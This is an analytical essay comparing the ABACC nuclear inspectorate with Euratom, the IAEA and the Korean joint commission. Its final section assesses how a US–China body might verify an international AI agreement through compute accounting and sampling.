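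Brazil's defenders start from the treaties. Moura (2024), a retired naval officer writing in the journal of Brazil's naval war college, argues that Brazil has legitimised its programme in every agreement it has signed. He is right that Brazil never gave up nuclear propulsion. Brazil may therefore build the submarine, but that doesn't settle how much checking it should accept.

The negotiators have time, because the submarine is years from delivery. In August 2025, *Brazil's nuclear submarine program advances with new contract for Naval Group* (Naval News) gave a delivery date of 2034 or later. A year later, *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행* (Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper) gave 2037. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had just visited the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó and promised money for the submarine, three months after his government cut 4.4 billion reais from the defence budget.

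Other countries will study the terms Brazil gets. South Korea told the IAEA in September 2026 that it wanted to begin talks on its own nuclear-powered submarines, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). It hopes to launch the first in the mid-2030s. South Korea has accepted the Additional Protocol, so the IAEA can look for undeclared material there more easily than in Brazil. If Brazil gets weak procedures, South Korea can ask for the same ones, and so can countries that the IAEA trusts less.

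### Could ABACC vouch for the fuel?

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in 2024 that ABACC's importance "will only grow" as Brazil takes up naval nuclear propulsion, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi praises Brazil's contributions to nuclear development*. He was visiting ABACC's headquarters and was unlikely to play down its importance there, but there is a case for his view. Argentine inspectors have been visiting the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant since the early 1990s and know its staff and routines. Brazil may also accept them more readily than inspectors from a country that has nuclear submarines.

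On the other hand, the submarine involves military secrets, whereas at Resende Brazil was protecting a centrifuge design from commercial competitors. Knowing the amount and enrichment of the fuel would help another navy estimate how fast the submarine can go and for how long, and Argentina has a navy in the same ocean. Brazil trusted Argentine engineers with its centrifuges, but it may be less willing to let them near a submarine's reactor.

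ABACC can probably confirm how much uranium goes into the submarine and how many fuel elements come out. While the fuel is on board, ABACC could offer direct assurance only if Brazil allowed seals or something similar on the submarine, and otherwise it could only report what the navy told it.

The answer matters more to Argentina than to most countries, because it gave up its freedom to build nuclear weapons in return for knowing what Brazil does with its uranium. If a growing share of Brazil's uranium comes under special procedures, Argentina will know less than it does now. If ABACC could not say where some of the uranium was, the two governments would also have a weaker case for refusing the Additional Protocol.

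Argentina has little formal power over the outcome. Under Article 13, the arrangement is between Brazil and the IAEA alone, and ABACC only has to pass on Brazil's notice. In practice ABACC has taken part in the talks, so the Argentine commissioners can follow them and object early. They may not want to object strongly, because Article 13 gives Argentina the same right to nuclear propulsion, and Argentina would find it hard to refuse limits it had secured on Brazil.

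### Presidents at odds

ABACC's inspections have continued even when the presidents of Argentina and Brazil were on bad terms. Argentina's Alberto Fernández and Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro did not get on. Fernández's successor, Javier Milei, called Lula corrupt and a communist during his successful 2023 presidential campaign, and the two have kept their distance since. ABACC completed its full inspection plan in 2020 despite the pandemic, and carried out more inspections in 2025 than in either of the two previous years.

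ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* credits the continuous support of both governments and the agency's independence. An agency has an interest in describing itself this way, but both governments have kept supplying money and inspectors. It also helps that ABACC needs little from presidents. Officials approve its plan and engineers carry it out, so an inspection can go ahead while the two leaders are insulting each other. Both countries also have a strong reason to stay, because leaving would end their special position under the nuclear export rules.

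But the quarrels of these years were about ideology and trade, and neither president accused the other of wanting a bomb. The nearest thing to a nuclear scare came in 2025, when Brazilian officials changed how they spoke about nuclear energy. The Argentine defence site Zona Militar described the change as a profound shock to the regional agenda, which seems exaggerated, since ABACC's inspections went on as before. Nobody yet knows how ABACC would cope if one country seriously suspected the other.

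Tight budgets are a more ordinary danger to ABACC. Argentina's nuclear policy for 2026 calls for private investment and fiscal discipline, according to World Nuclear News' *Argentina sees exports as a key nuclear policy objective*, and Milei's government has stopped work on a small reactor called CAREM. If the state commission shrinks, ABACC will have fewer inspectors to borrow, and a private company may be less willing to lend an engineer for several weeks a year.

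There is little sign of this so far. The number of inspectors fell only from 100 to 98 between 2024 and 2025. In the last week of October 2026, ABACC trained ten new Argentine inspectors in Buenos Aires, about a fifth of the number of Argentines on its 2024 list. Some of the ten may be replacing people who have left.

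## Other regional and two-state inspectorates

If ABACC started quickly because it had only two members, other small inspectorates should have started quickly too. Governments have set up very few bodies to inspect nuclear material, so ABACC can be compared with only a few others. Six West European countries founded Euratom in 1957, and North and South Korea created a joint commission to arrange inspections in 1992. The IAEA, which is open to countries worldwide, started at about the same time as Euratom.

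| Body | Members at the start | Founding text | First inspection | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | 2 | July 1991 | July–December 1992 | 12–17 months |
| Euratom | 6 | March 1957 | May–December 1960 | 38–45 months |
| IAEA | Worldwide | 1956 | 1962 | 5–6 years |
| Korean commission | 2 | January 1992 | None | – |

Excluding the Koreas, the bodies with more members took longer. But ABACC also started thirty years after the others, when inspection methods already existed.

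### Why Euratom took three years

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom treaty in Rome on 25 March 1957. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a lawyer at the European Commission, writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the six countries included safeguards mainly so that they could import nuclear material from the United States. The United States was the largest supplier and insisted that buyers keep track of the material and use it only for civilian purposes. The safeguards were also meant to stop West Germany from developing a bomb.

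The Euratom Treaty came into force on 1 January 1958, and the first rules on nuclear accounting followed in 1959. Euratom set up its inspectorate in May 1960. By the end of that year, its inspectors had worked in every member state that had nuclear plants.

Ratifying the Euratom treaty took just over nine months, compared with just under five for ABACC's. Having six countries instead of two therefore added about four months at this stage, out of the 21 to 33 months by which Euratom was slower. Most of the delay came after ratification, while Euratom wrote its rules and recruited its own staff. ABACC adapted the IAEA's methods and borrowed inspectors from the two national commissions. Euratom had no IAEA methods to adapt, since the IAEA had not yet inspected anything.

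The number of members may also have slowed the writing of the rules, because member governments have to approve Euratom's accounting regulations. But two countries starting an inspectorate in 1957 would also have had to work out how to inspect a nuclear plant.

The IAEA's figure of five or six years is even weaker evidence about the effect of size. The IAEA can inspect a country only under an agreement with it, and it concluded the first such agreement in 1959, so some of those years passed before any country had agreed to be inspected.

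Euratom's six members also accepted stricter terms than Argentina and Brazil did later. Plant operators report directly to the European Commission, and their governments cannot intervene. Inspectors may see all the places, records and people they need to at any time. If someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the president of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days.

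The Commission can also punish a company that breaks the rules, with penalties ranging from a warning to the removal of the company's nuclear material. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency article, the Commission imposed penalties in eight cases between 1990 and 2006. It issued warnings in seven and placed a German fuel company under administration in the other. ABACC has no comparable power. A small membership may make it easier to agree on inspections, but it does not seem to make governments accept stricter ones.

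Euratom is now much larger than ABACC. In 2016 it had more than 130 inspectors, all permanent officials, who carried out 1,167 inspections. It monitored about 700 installations that year, compared with ABACC's 75 in 2025.

### Two inspectorates at the same plant

The NPT required Euratom's members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards too. It allowed countries to make their agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, and Euratom's members had asked for the group option so that they could keep their own system. The agreement signed on 5 April 1973 covered all six founders except France, together with Denmark and Ireland (IAEA 1973). By then Euratom had been inspecting for more than twelve years.

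According to a contemporary IAEA account, the agreement's inspection rules were much more detailed than those in other agreements because Euratom already had its own inspectorate. Euratom collected the operators' figures, checked them and sent the IAEA a report every month. At plants that handled only natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, to watch Euratom's inspectors work. The two bodies formed joint teams at enrichment plants and at plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

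The joint teams were supposed to prevent duplication, but the two bodies still duplicated much of each other's work. In April 1992 they agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which one inspector would do each job for both bodies, with quality checks so that each body could still reach its own conclusion. They would also share laboratories and equipment. The IAEA says this cut its inspections in these countries by nearly 25 per cent.

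This arrangement came 19 years after the first agreement. Argentina and Brazil avoided some of that delay by starting from Euratom's agreement. But the IAEA did not simply give ABACC the terms it had just given Euratom, and in the mid-1990s it was still duplicating much of ABACC's work.

The clearest case of extra members causing delay came later, with the Additional Protocol for Euratom's members without nuclear weapons. It took effect on 30 April 2004, about seven years after the IAEA's board approved the model text, because every member state had to ratify it first. A small group has fewer members to wait for, but they can also agree to refuse. Argentina and Brazil would need approval from only two congresses, and they still have no Additional Protocol.

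### The Korean commission

North and South Korea attempted mutual inspection at almost the same time as Argentina and Brazil. They reached agreement on 31 December 1991, and their joint declaration on denuclearisation is dated 20 January 1992. Both promised not to make, possess or use nuclear weapons. They also gave up enrichment and reprocessing plants, which Argentina and Brazil have never done.

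The declaration left the details of inspection to a Joint Nuclear Control Commission, which the two governments had to set up within a month of the declaration taking effect. Each side could inspect sites "selected by the other side and agreed upon between the two sides". This wording gave the inspected government a veto over every site and ruled out surprise inspections, because inspectors needed its approval before each visit. South Korea wanted inspections at short notice, which the North rejected.

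The negotiators soon disagreed about the commission's purpose. On 27 February the North proposed that it also take "joint actions against nuclear threats outside the Korean Peninsula", according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Adds New Demand in Koreans’ Nuclear Talks* (1992). The newspaper took this to mean Japan. That task would have given the commission's members much more to disagree about than uranium accounts.

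On 14 March the two Koreas agreed that mutual inspections should take place within three months. The commission first met on 19 March, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Two Koreas Launch Joint Nuclear Committee* reported that it made little progress on inspection. The new accord did not appear to set the North a strict schedule, and it did not mention Yongbyon, the North's main nuclear complex. Officials in Seoul feared that the North was stalling while it finished a weapon or hid its plants.

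If the Koreas had kept to the three-month timetable, inspections would have started by mid-June 1992, less than five months after the date on the declaration and before ABACC's Secretariat opened. But the commission met 13 times in 1992 and 1993 without agreeing on how to inspect anything. NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization* describes the commission as stalled since 1993.

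The IAEA got further. North Korea had signed a safeguards agreement with it on 30 January 1992, and its inspectors were working there later that year. They found inconsistencies in the North's initial declaration, and the North then refused the special inspections that might have explained them. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Repeats Vow to Refuse Inspections of Key Nuclear Sites* reported that in August 1994 the North was still keeping inspectors out of two sites at Yongbyon, a refusal it called "our unshakable will".

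In Korea, the IAEA began inspecting while the two Koreas' joint body was still discussing the rules. The IAEA already had rules, instruments and trained inspectors, and it did not need the two Koreas to agree on each visit. It could not force the North to open the disputed sites, but it found enough to know that something was wrong.

The Korean commission would probably have failed even with better wording. *A Study on the Nuclear Development of North Korea (1992)*, published in South Korea that June, pointed out that the declaration could achieve its goals only if the North sincerely meant to give up nuclear weapons. A government with plutonium to hide will object to any clause that might reveal it. Still, without the veto, the North would have had to refuse inspections more openly, and the South might have learned its intentions sooner.

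### Three conditions for another ABACC

In December 2014 Dunlap interviewed ABACC's two planning and evaluation officers, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina. They said ABACC had been possible because the two countries had compatible technical systems, had built up political and military confidence in each other, and were willing to accept strict inspection.

They disagreed about whether ABACC could be copied. Peixoto thought parts of it could work even in the Middle East, although he admitted that it would be hard between countries with less confidence in each other or with a different nuclear status. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful because she thought the history between Argentina and Brazil was unique. In her view, the two countries' engineers had learned to trust each other first, and their trust had then spread up to the politicians.

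Her account is only partly right, since some of Brazil's nuclear officials resisted inspection and the presidents had to insist on it. But she has a good point about timing, because engineers need years to get to know a neighbour's plants, far longer than two presidents need to sign a declaration.

Euratom's members did not meet the technical condition when they signed the treaty, and adopted common accounting rules two years later. Governments can therefore agree to inspection before they have compatible systems, but inspectors need those systems to start work. Leaving the technical work until after the signing lengthens the start-up time, which partly explains why Euratom looks slow beside ABACC.

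Other countries could also get help meeting this condition. At a 1998 workshop summarised by Doyle, several participants said that safeguards training at Los Alamos, an American nuclear laboratory, had helped make ABACC possible. Argentine and Brazilian specialists had learned the same methods and vocabulary there. The participants may have overrated American help because Los Alamos was one of the hosts. But Marzo, who had no such reason to overrate it, was among those who credited it with ABACC's speed.

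The parties' confidence in each other is harder to judge. Euratom's members were already partners in the European Coal and Steel Community, but one purpose of the safeguards was to keep watch on West Germany. The members needed enough confidence in each other to let inspectors in, but if they had trusted each other completely, they would not have needed inspectors. The two Koreas had much less confidence in each other. Nautilus Institute (2015) describes security cooperation among the states of Northeast Asia in those years as "virtually nil".

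The condition about willingness is nearly circular, because a country that refuses inspection will not be inspected. It is more useful to ask why a government would be willing. Euratom's members wanted American uranium, and Argentina and Brazil wanted other countries to stop restricting their access to technology. North Korea had also promised to accept inspection, but it evidently valued keeping the two sites closed more than what it stood to gain.

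### Who might copy it

South Korea has shown the most practical interest in ABACC. In 2006 the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control signed a cooperation agreement with ABACC on nuclear accounting. Dunlap reports that it allows information exchanges, short visits to safeguarded plants, and joint work on measuring samples. It renews automatically every two years and was still in force in 2022. North Korea is not a party, so the agreement can improve South Korea's methods but does not bring the two Koreas' systems closer together.

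Dunlap also wonders whether an ABACC could work between India and Pakistan. He argues that they must have built considerable confidence in each other to live as nuclear-armed neighbours for almost 25 years. This is unconvincing, because fear of retaliation could explain it equally well. The technical condition is more promising, since both countries have some plants under IAEA safeguards and people who know how to account for nuclear material.

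India and Pakistan could also start by inspecting only civilian plants. Euratom inspects civilian material in France but exempts material that France is processing or storing for defence. France had exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960, three months before Euratom set up its inspectorate. The exemption worked in Western Europe because France's neighbours were its allies and did not expect a nuclear attack from it. But Indian inspectors who counted the fuel at a Pakistani power station would learn nothing about the weapons that worry India.

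Middle Eastern interest in the ABACC model goes back to Marzo's talk in Israel in the mid-1990s. In the ISIS transcript, he tells his audience that Argentina and Brazil had once been under the same limited safeguards as Israel. But Israel has nuclear weapons and its neighbours do not, so an agency that inspected everything would require Israel to give up its weapons first. Dunlap considers this imbalance a reason the model is unlikely to succeed there, as in Korea.

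A United Nations working committee met in New York from 1 to 3 September 2026 to discuss a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. According to ABACC (2026), the committee invited the agency to share its experience, and ABACC officer Christian Elechosa spoke about arrangements for checking compliance. ABACC was giving advice, and there is no sign that any Middle Eastern government has proposed a similar agency. A zone would not necessarily need one, because existing zones rely on IAEA safeguards. Peixoto and Fernández Moreno both said that many countries are more comfortable joining such a zone than accepting a strict inspectorate. Dunlap counts 114 countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones, while ABACC still has two members.

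Most participants at the 1998 workshop doubted that lessons from one case would apply to another. They thought Iran, Iraq and North Korea had much stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than Argentina or Brazil ever had.

Argentina and Brazil have found it hard to repeat ABACC's speed in other joint projects. CEBRI's *Brazil-Argentina Critical Minerals Cooperation*, an article in a Brazilian foreign policy journal, considers whether ABACC could be a precedent for working together on lithium and niobium. It points out that a joint satellite, now due for launch in 2027, is years late. The two countries also planned research reactors based on the same design, and in late 2025 they were still negotiating the next stage of the Brazilian one, more than a decade after the projects began. These projects have moved slowly even though they involve only two governments, which had already worked together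 for decades.

The article attributes the difference to what each country stands to gain. Both benefited from avoiding a nuclear arms race, whereas they compete for profits and foreign investment in mining. Cost probably matters too, since a satellite or a reactor needs large sums from two unstable budgets, while ABACC needs a few million dollars a year.

### What so few cases can prove

Of the two joint bodies that pairs of states created to inspect nuclear material, ABACC succeeded and the Korean commission failed. Suppose that such bodies really have a 10 per cent chance of ever carrying out an inspection. The probability of exactly one success in two attempts would be

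2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

The answer would be the same if the real chance were 90 per cent, so the record cannot show whether the idea nearly always fails or nearly always works.

Counting only the bodies that governments created also makes the idea look better than it is. Brazil turned down or put off several plans for mutual inspection before 1990, and other countries may have dropped similar plans without telling anyone.

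These cases also cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of preparation. ABACC had two members, years of earlier contact and the IAEA's methods to copy, while the Korean commission had two members but very little preparation. No nuclear inspectorate has ever been set up by the kinds of countries that would provide a fairer test, which are two countries that trusted each other but had never worked together on nuclear matters, or a larger group that had prepared as thoroughly as Argentina and Brazil.

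## Could a two-state body verify an AI agreement sooner?

The United States and China are the most likely pair to try an AI version of ABACC, because they have most of the world's advanced computing power. They don't yet have an agreement that an inspector could check. In September 2026 they agreed only to keep talking about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. But since at least 2023, researchers have been working out how states could verify a stronger agreement, and their methods help in judging whether a two-state body could start sooner than a global one.

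### What researchers have proposed

In an early paper on the subject, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed nuclear plant inspections, nuclear test bans, and the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. He concluded that states had already dealt with problems like those of AI verification, but that they would need to prepare. Engineers would have to find ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what the chips were working on. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could extend later.

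Baker argues from history that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. International inspectors started with research reactors and later covered all the nuclear plants in a state. The superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. These systems started with narrow coverage, but ABACC covered all the nuclear material in both its member countries from the beginning. Baker's history therefore supports an AI agreement with narrow rules, regardless of how many members it has.

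*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods. Governments can use five of them without anyone's permission: satellite images, whistleblowers, electricity monitoring, customs records and financial records. Three require the other government to let inspectors into data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The other two depend on chips that report where they are or what they are doing. Only the inspections need an agency like ABACC, so two rivals could begin some checking on the day they signed an agreement.

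In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification and analyse techniques that include repeating part of a developer's declared work and physically measuring chips to estimate how much computing they have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives rough estimates of how long engineers would need to develop various tools. It also calls research on AI verification "nascent", which is a good reason not to base a treaty's start date on those estimates. AI inspectors would have few tested methods to copy, so they would start closer to Euratom's position than to ABACC's.

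Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes a regional version of the idea in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. New AI chips would produce signed records of large training runs, and regional authorities would check those records under organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN in South-East Asia, or Mercosur, the trade bloc to which Argentina and Brazil belong. He also wants a global institution with a role like the IAEA's. He argues for regional authorities on grounds of fairness more than speed, because he thinks richer countries should not do all the verifying.

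None of these proposals uses ABACC as its main model or mainly argues for starting with two states. The closest to an official argument for starting with two came from Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, he called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. But he was defending talks, which are much easier to accept than inspectors.

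### The case for starting with two

The concentration of AI computing in two countries is a better argument for a two-state start than anything in ABACC's history. Argentina and Brazil held only a small part of the world's nuclear material, so ABACC could do little about nuclear dangers elsewhere. A body run by the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI computing from the start. Gomes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI on clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI systems. The United States has about three-quarters of the clusters' total performance and China about 15 per cent. A global body would need both countries too, and its other members would add only about 10 per cent. Waiting for those members would cause a long delay for little extra coverage.

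Only two countries would have to ratify the agreement, but one slow legislature could still delay it, as Brazil's did with the IAEA agreement. The US Senate could be even slower, since a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes there. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can cancel it.

Borrowing staff would also save time, as it did for ABACC, but many of the people who understand large training runs work for the companies that inspectors would visit. When Argentina's nuclear commission lent ABACC an engineer for three weeks, it went without his work for that time. An AI company that lent an engineer would also face objections from its competitors, because the same body would inspect them.

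A joint agency would be a poor safeguard against industrial espionage between the United States and China. ABACC could serve as one because Brazil trusted Argentina more than it trusted the IAEA, but American companies are unlikely to trust Chinese engineers more than engineers from a third country such as Switzerland. The possible loss is also greater, because someone who steals a centrifuge design still has to build the centrifuges, while the weights of an AI model, the numbers that training produces, are a file that a thief with enough chips could use the same day.

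Instruments might make a better buffer than people. Gomes describes a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put AI chips in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor to check how they are used. The processor could confirm that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. Its designers admit that early versions may have to sacrifice some security or handle only simple rules. Older chips with few or none of these protections would stay in use for years.

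A two-state body could later link up with a global one, as ABACC did with the IAEA. It would need to, because other countries might suspect the two largest AI powers of making rules to suit themselves. China says that the United Nations should have the central role. President Donald Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article by the US government broadcaster VOA ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's term for AI). His position makes a bilateral agreement more likely than a global one while he is president, but it also makes a later link less likely, whereas Argentina and Brazil both wanted ABACC to link up with the IAEA.

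### Counting computation

Nuclear inspectors can compare a facility's records with its uranium because the uranium is still there to measure. A finished calculation leaves no such material, so compute accounting means checking the work a developer declares against the work its declared chips could have done. This is more like estimating the capacity of the enrichment plant at Resende than balancing a uranium account.

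Suppose that a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, and that it uses 40 per cent of this capacity for 90 days. It can't use all of it, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

If the developer's records explain 95 per cent of this, the unexplained 5 per cent is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Wasil and colleagues put the figure for the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25. An unexplained 5 per cent at one site over three months could therefore hide the training of a system that would have been among the best in the world two or three years earlier. The hidden system would probably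 be better than those earlier ones, because developers have since learned to get more from the same number of operations.

Nuclear accounting is more precise, with expected errors of a few tenths of one per cent for uranium plants and about 1 per cent for plutonium plants. But an error percentage is hard to judge without deciding how much missing computation would matter, and AI has no agreed equivalent of the nuclear "significant quantity". The closest legal equivalent is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

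If inspectors adopted that threshold and wanted a gap of 10^25 to equal three standard deviations, they would need a standard deviation of about 0.33 × 10^25. That is about 1 per cent of the total for the imaginary data centre, similar to the figure for a plutonium plant. At a site with a million chips, the same standard deviation would be 0.1 per cent of the total, which is more precise than the IAEA expects even of uranium plants.

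A developer could cheat most easily by understating the 40 per cent figure. If the chips ran at 45 per cent of capacity, the undeclared work would come to 3.9 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the European threshold. Inspectors would have to measure usage independently or take the developer's word for it, much as outsiders had to take Brazil's word for the efficiency of its centrifuges. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a data centre's energy use into an approximate number of operations, but warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Chips draw power even while they wait for data, so inspectors would have trouble distinguishing 40 per cent from 45 with an electricity meter.

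Sampling looks more promising than adding up totals. Divide the data centre's work into blocks of 1,000 chips for one hour, which gives 216,000 blocks in 90 days. Suppose that the operator used 5 per cent of them, or 10,800, for a secret project and entered false work in the log. The formula that the IAEA uses for drums of uranium gives the number of blocks that inspectors must check for a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one false one:

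216,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/10,800)) ≈ 46

For each block, the inspectors would load the model's saved state, repeat the hour's work on chips they trusted, and compare the result with the one in the log. Baker and colleagues analyse this kind of repetition. Checking 46 blocks would take about 0.02 per cent of the computing the data centre did in the period.

The result is encouraging, but it depends on generous assumptions. The developer must have saved enough information to repeat any block, with no way to change it afterwards. The inspectors must be allowed to run the developer's code, which brings back the danger of espionage. A careful developer could also cheat by doing secret work alongside all the declared work. The repeated blocks would then match the log, and the inspectors would have to notice that each one had finished a few minutes early.

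Neither totals nor samples can reveal undeclared chips. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the American Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, or 5 per cent of the 100,000 in the imaginary data centre. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 5,000 chips need 7.5 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and a satellite might easily miss them. The full 100,000 would need 150 megawatts and be much harder to hide, though Wasil and colleagues mention that a government could put a data centre underground or pump its heat into a lake.

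### Difficulties that ABACC never had

A threshold for computation will become outdated sooner than a significant quantity. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as they are now, while 10^25 operations will probably produce a better model each year. Operations also differ in precision. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers can often do about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Negotiators could specify the type of number and revise the threshold regularly, as Baker recommends. They could also count chips instead of operations, a cruder measure that two governments could agree on much sooner.

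Copying is a worse problem, because it has no nuclear equivalent. A model whose weights have leaked can be on thousands of computers, while a missing cylinder of uranium is in one place. By 2025 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million public ones, and people could run compressed versions of some on ordinary machines. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. No inspectorate could keep track of all these copies and modifications. It could watch the training of the most powerful new models, which takes thousands of chips, and check what developers did before release, but it could do very little afterward.

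The United States and China are also clearly competing over AI, whereas historians disagree about whether Argentina and Brazil were ever nuclear rivals. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes his view that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government might then refuse limits because it hopes to win.

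The Cold War offers the best evidence against this pessimism. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile, yet they told each other where their nuclear missile bases were and sent inspectors to check. They signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 and began inspections in July 1988, less than seven months later. ABACC took 12 to 17 months. So two enemies can start inspecting each other quickly, using their own inspectors instead of a joint agency.

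But the superpowers had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Missiles are large and easy to count, and satellites had already shown each side roughly what the other had. The two governments had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for almost twenty years. They also both wanted this treaty, whereas the Korean commission of 1992 never inspected anything because North Korea did not want inspections. Whether the United States and China both want limits on AI probably matters more than how much they dislike each other.

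Some of the obstacles are outside the two member countries. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Inspectors compiling an initial inventory of chips would want to compare each government's list with TSMC's delivery records. A US–China inspectorate would therefore need help from Taiwan, whose status is one of the most serious disputes between its two members.

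Data centres are also more widely spread than Epoch AI's performance figures suggest. Gomes cites a count of the regions where cloud companies rent out GPUs, with 49 in the United States and China and 52 in the rest of the world. A Chinese company can rent chips in a third country, where a US–China inspectorate would have no right of entry. On 16 November 2026 the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

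An inspection treaty could require each government to declare the computing its companies rent abroad. But inspectors could check the declarations on site only if the host country agreed. Each such agreement would reduce the speed advantage of having only two members.

### How much changes in twelve months

METR, an American research group, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a system can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If this task horizon doubles every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, it grows eightfold in a year. A system that could do a one-hour task when two governments signed a treaty would have successors doing eight-hour tasks a year later. The table applies the same assumption to the nuclear inspectorates.

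| Nuclear interval | Months | Task horizon at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 declaration to first inspections between the two commissions | 2–8 | 1.4–4 times |
| Signing of the 1991 treaty to ABACC's first inspection | 12–17 | 8–19 times |
| 1990 declaration to ABACC's first inspection | 20–25 | 32–76 times |
| Signing of the 1991 treaty to the IAEA agreement taking effect | 32 | 256 times |
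| Signing of the Euratom treaty to its first inspection | 38–45 | about 700–2,400 times |

The larger numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since they depend on the trend continuing at the same pace for years. The measure also allows a system to fail half the time, which would make it of little use for many jobs. Most of the tasks involve software and have clear goals, and even the longest are too short to test the best systems properly. Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to the horizon, because a system can get much better at programming without getting much better at helping someone make a weapon.

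Even so, the table shows that what a treaty covers matters as much as how soon inspections can start. Chips and data centres last for years, so a limit on the number of chips in a building would still be worth checking 17 months after signing. A list of forbidden abilities and the tests for them could be out of date before the first inspector arrived. If inspectors could start as quickly as ABACC's did, a treaty about hardware would probably be practical, but a treaty about particular models would need some other way to stay up to date.

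The Argentine and Brazilian nuclear commissions began inspecting before there was a treaty, so they are a better example than ABACC of how to start quickly. American and Chinese government specialists could likewise inspect a few data centres while lawyers worked on a treaty. But the specialists would have no legal right to be there and no neutral agency to handle a discrepancy, which could be dangerous between two countries that already suspect each other.

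### What the United States and China have begun

Contacts between China and the United States over AI in late 2026 look most like those between Argentina and Brazil in 1985, when the two neighbours had a declaration and a working group but no inspections. The first AI dialogue took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in Taiwan's United Daily News, says Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and American treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it.

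Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping made the dialogue permanent and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' announcements, quoted in the ChinaTechNews.com article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House wrote of "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council of "AI". In a treaty, that difference could determine which systems inspectors may look at.

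The incident channel has a rough counterpart in the messages that Argentina and Brazil sent each other in 1983 and 1987, before they announced that they could enrich uranium. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would likely be used if, for example, an AI agent broke into websites in the other country. He thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably hire technical staff. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

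Some influential people in China would support the reporting requirement. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that governments could require AI companies to report incidents, as airlines do. He and other Chinese experts at the forum rejected American executives' calls to slow AI down but favoured working with the United States on safety, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Their position leaves more room for an agreement on testing and reporting than for one that limits computing power.

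Even a well-run channel between two governments would be much weaker than ABACC's reporting. Each government would decide what to tell the other, whereas ABACC informs both at once.

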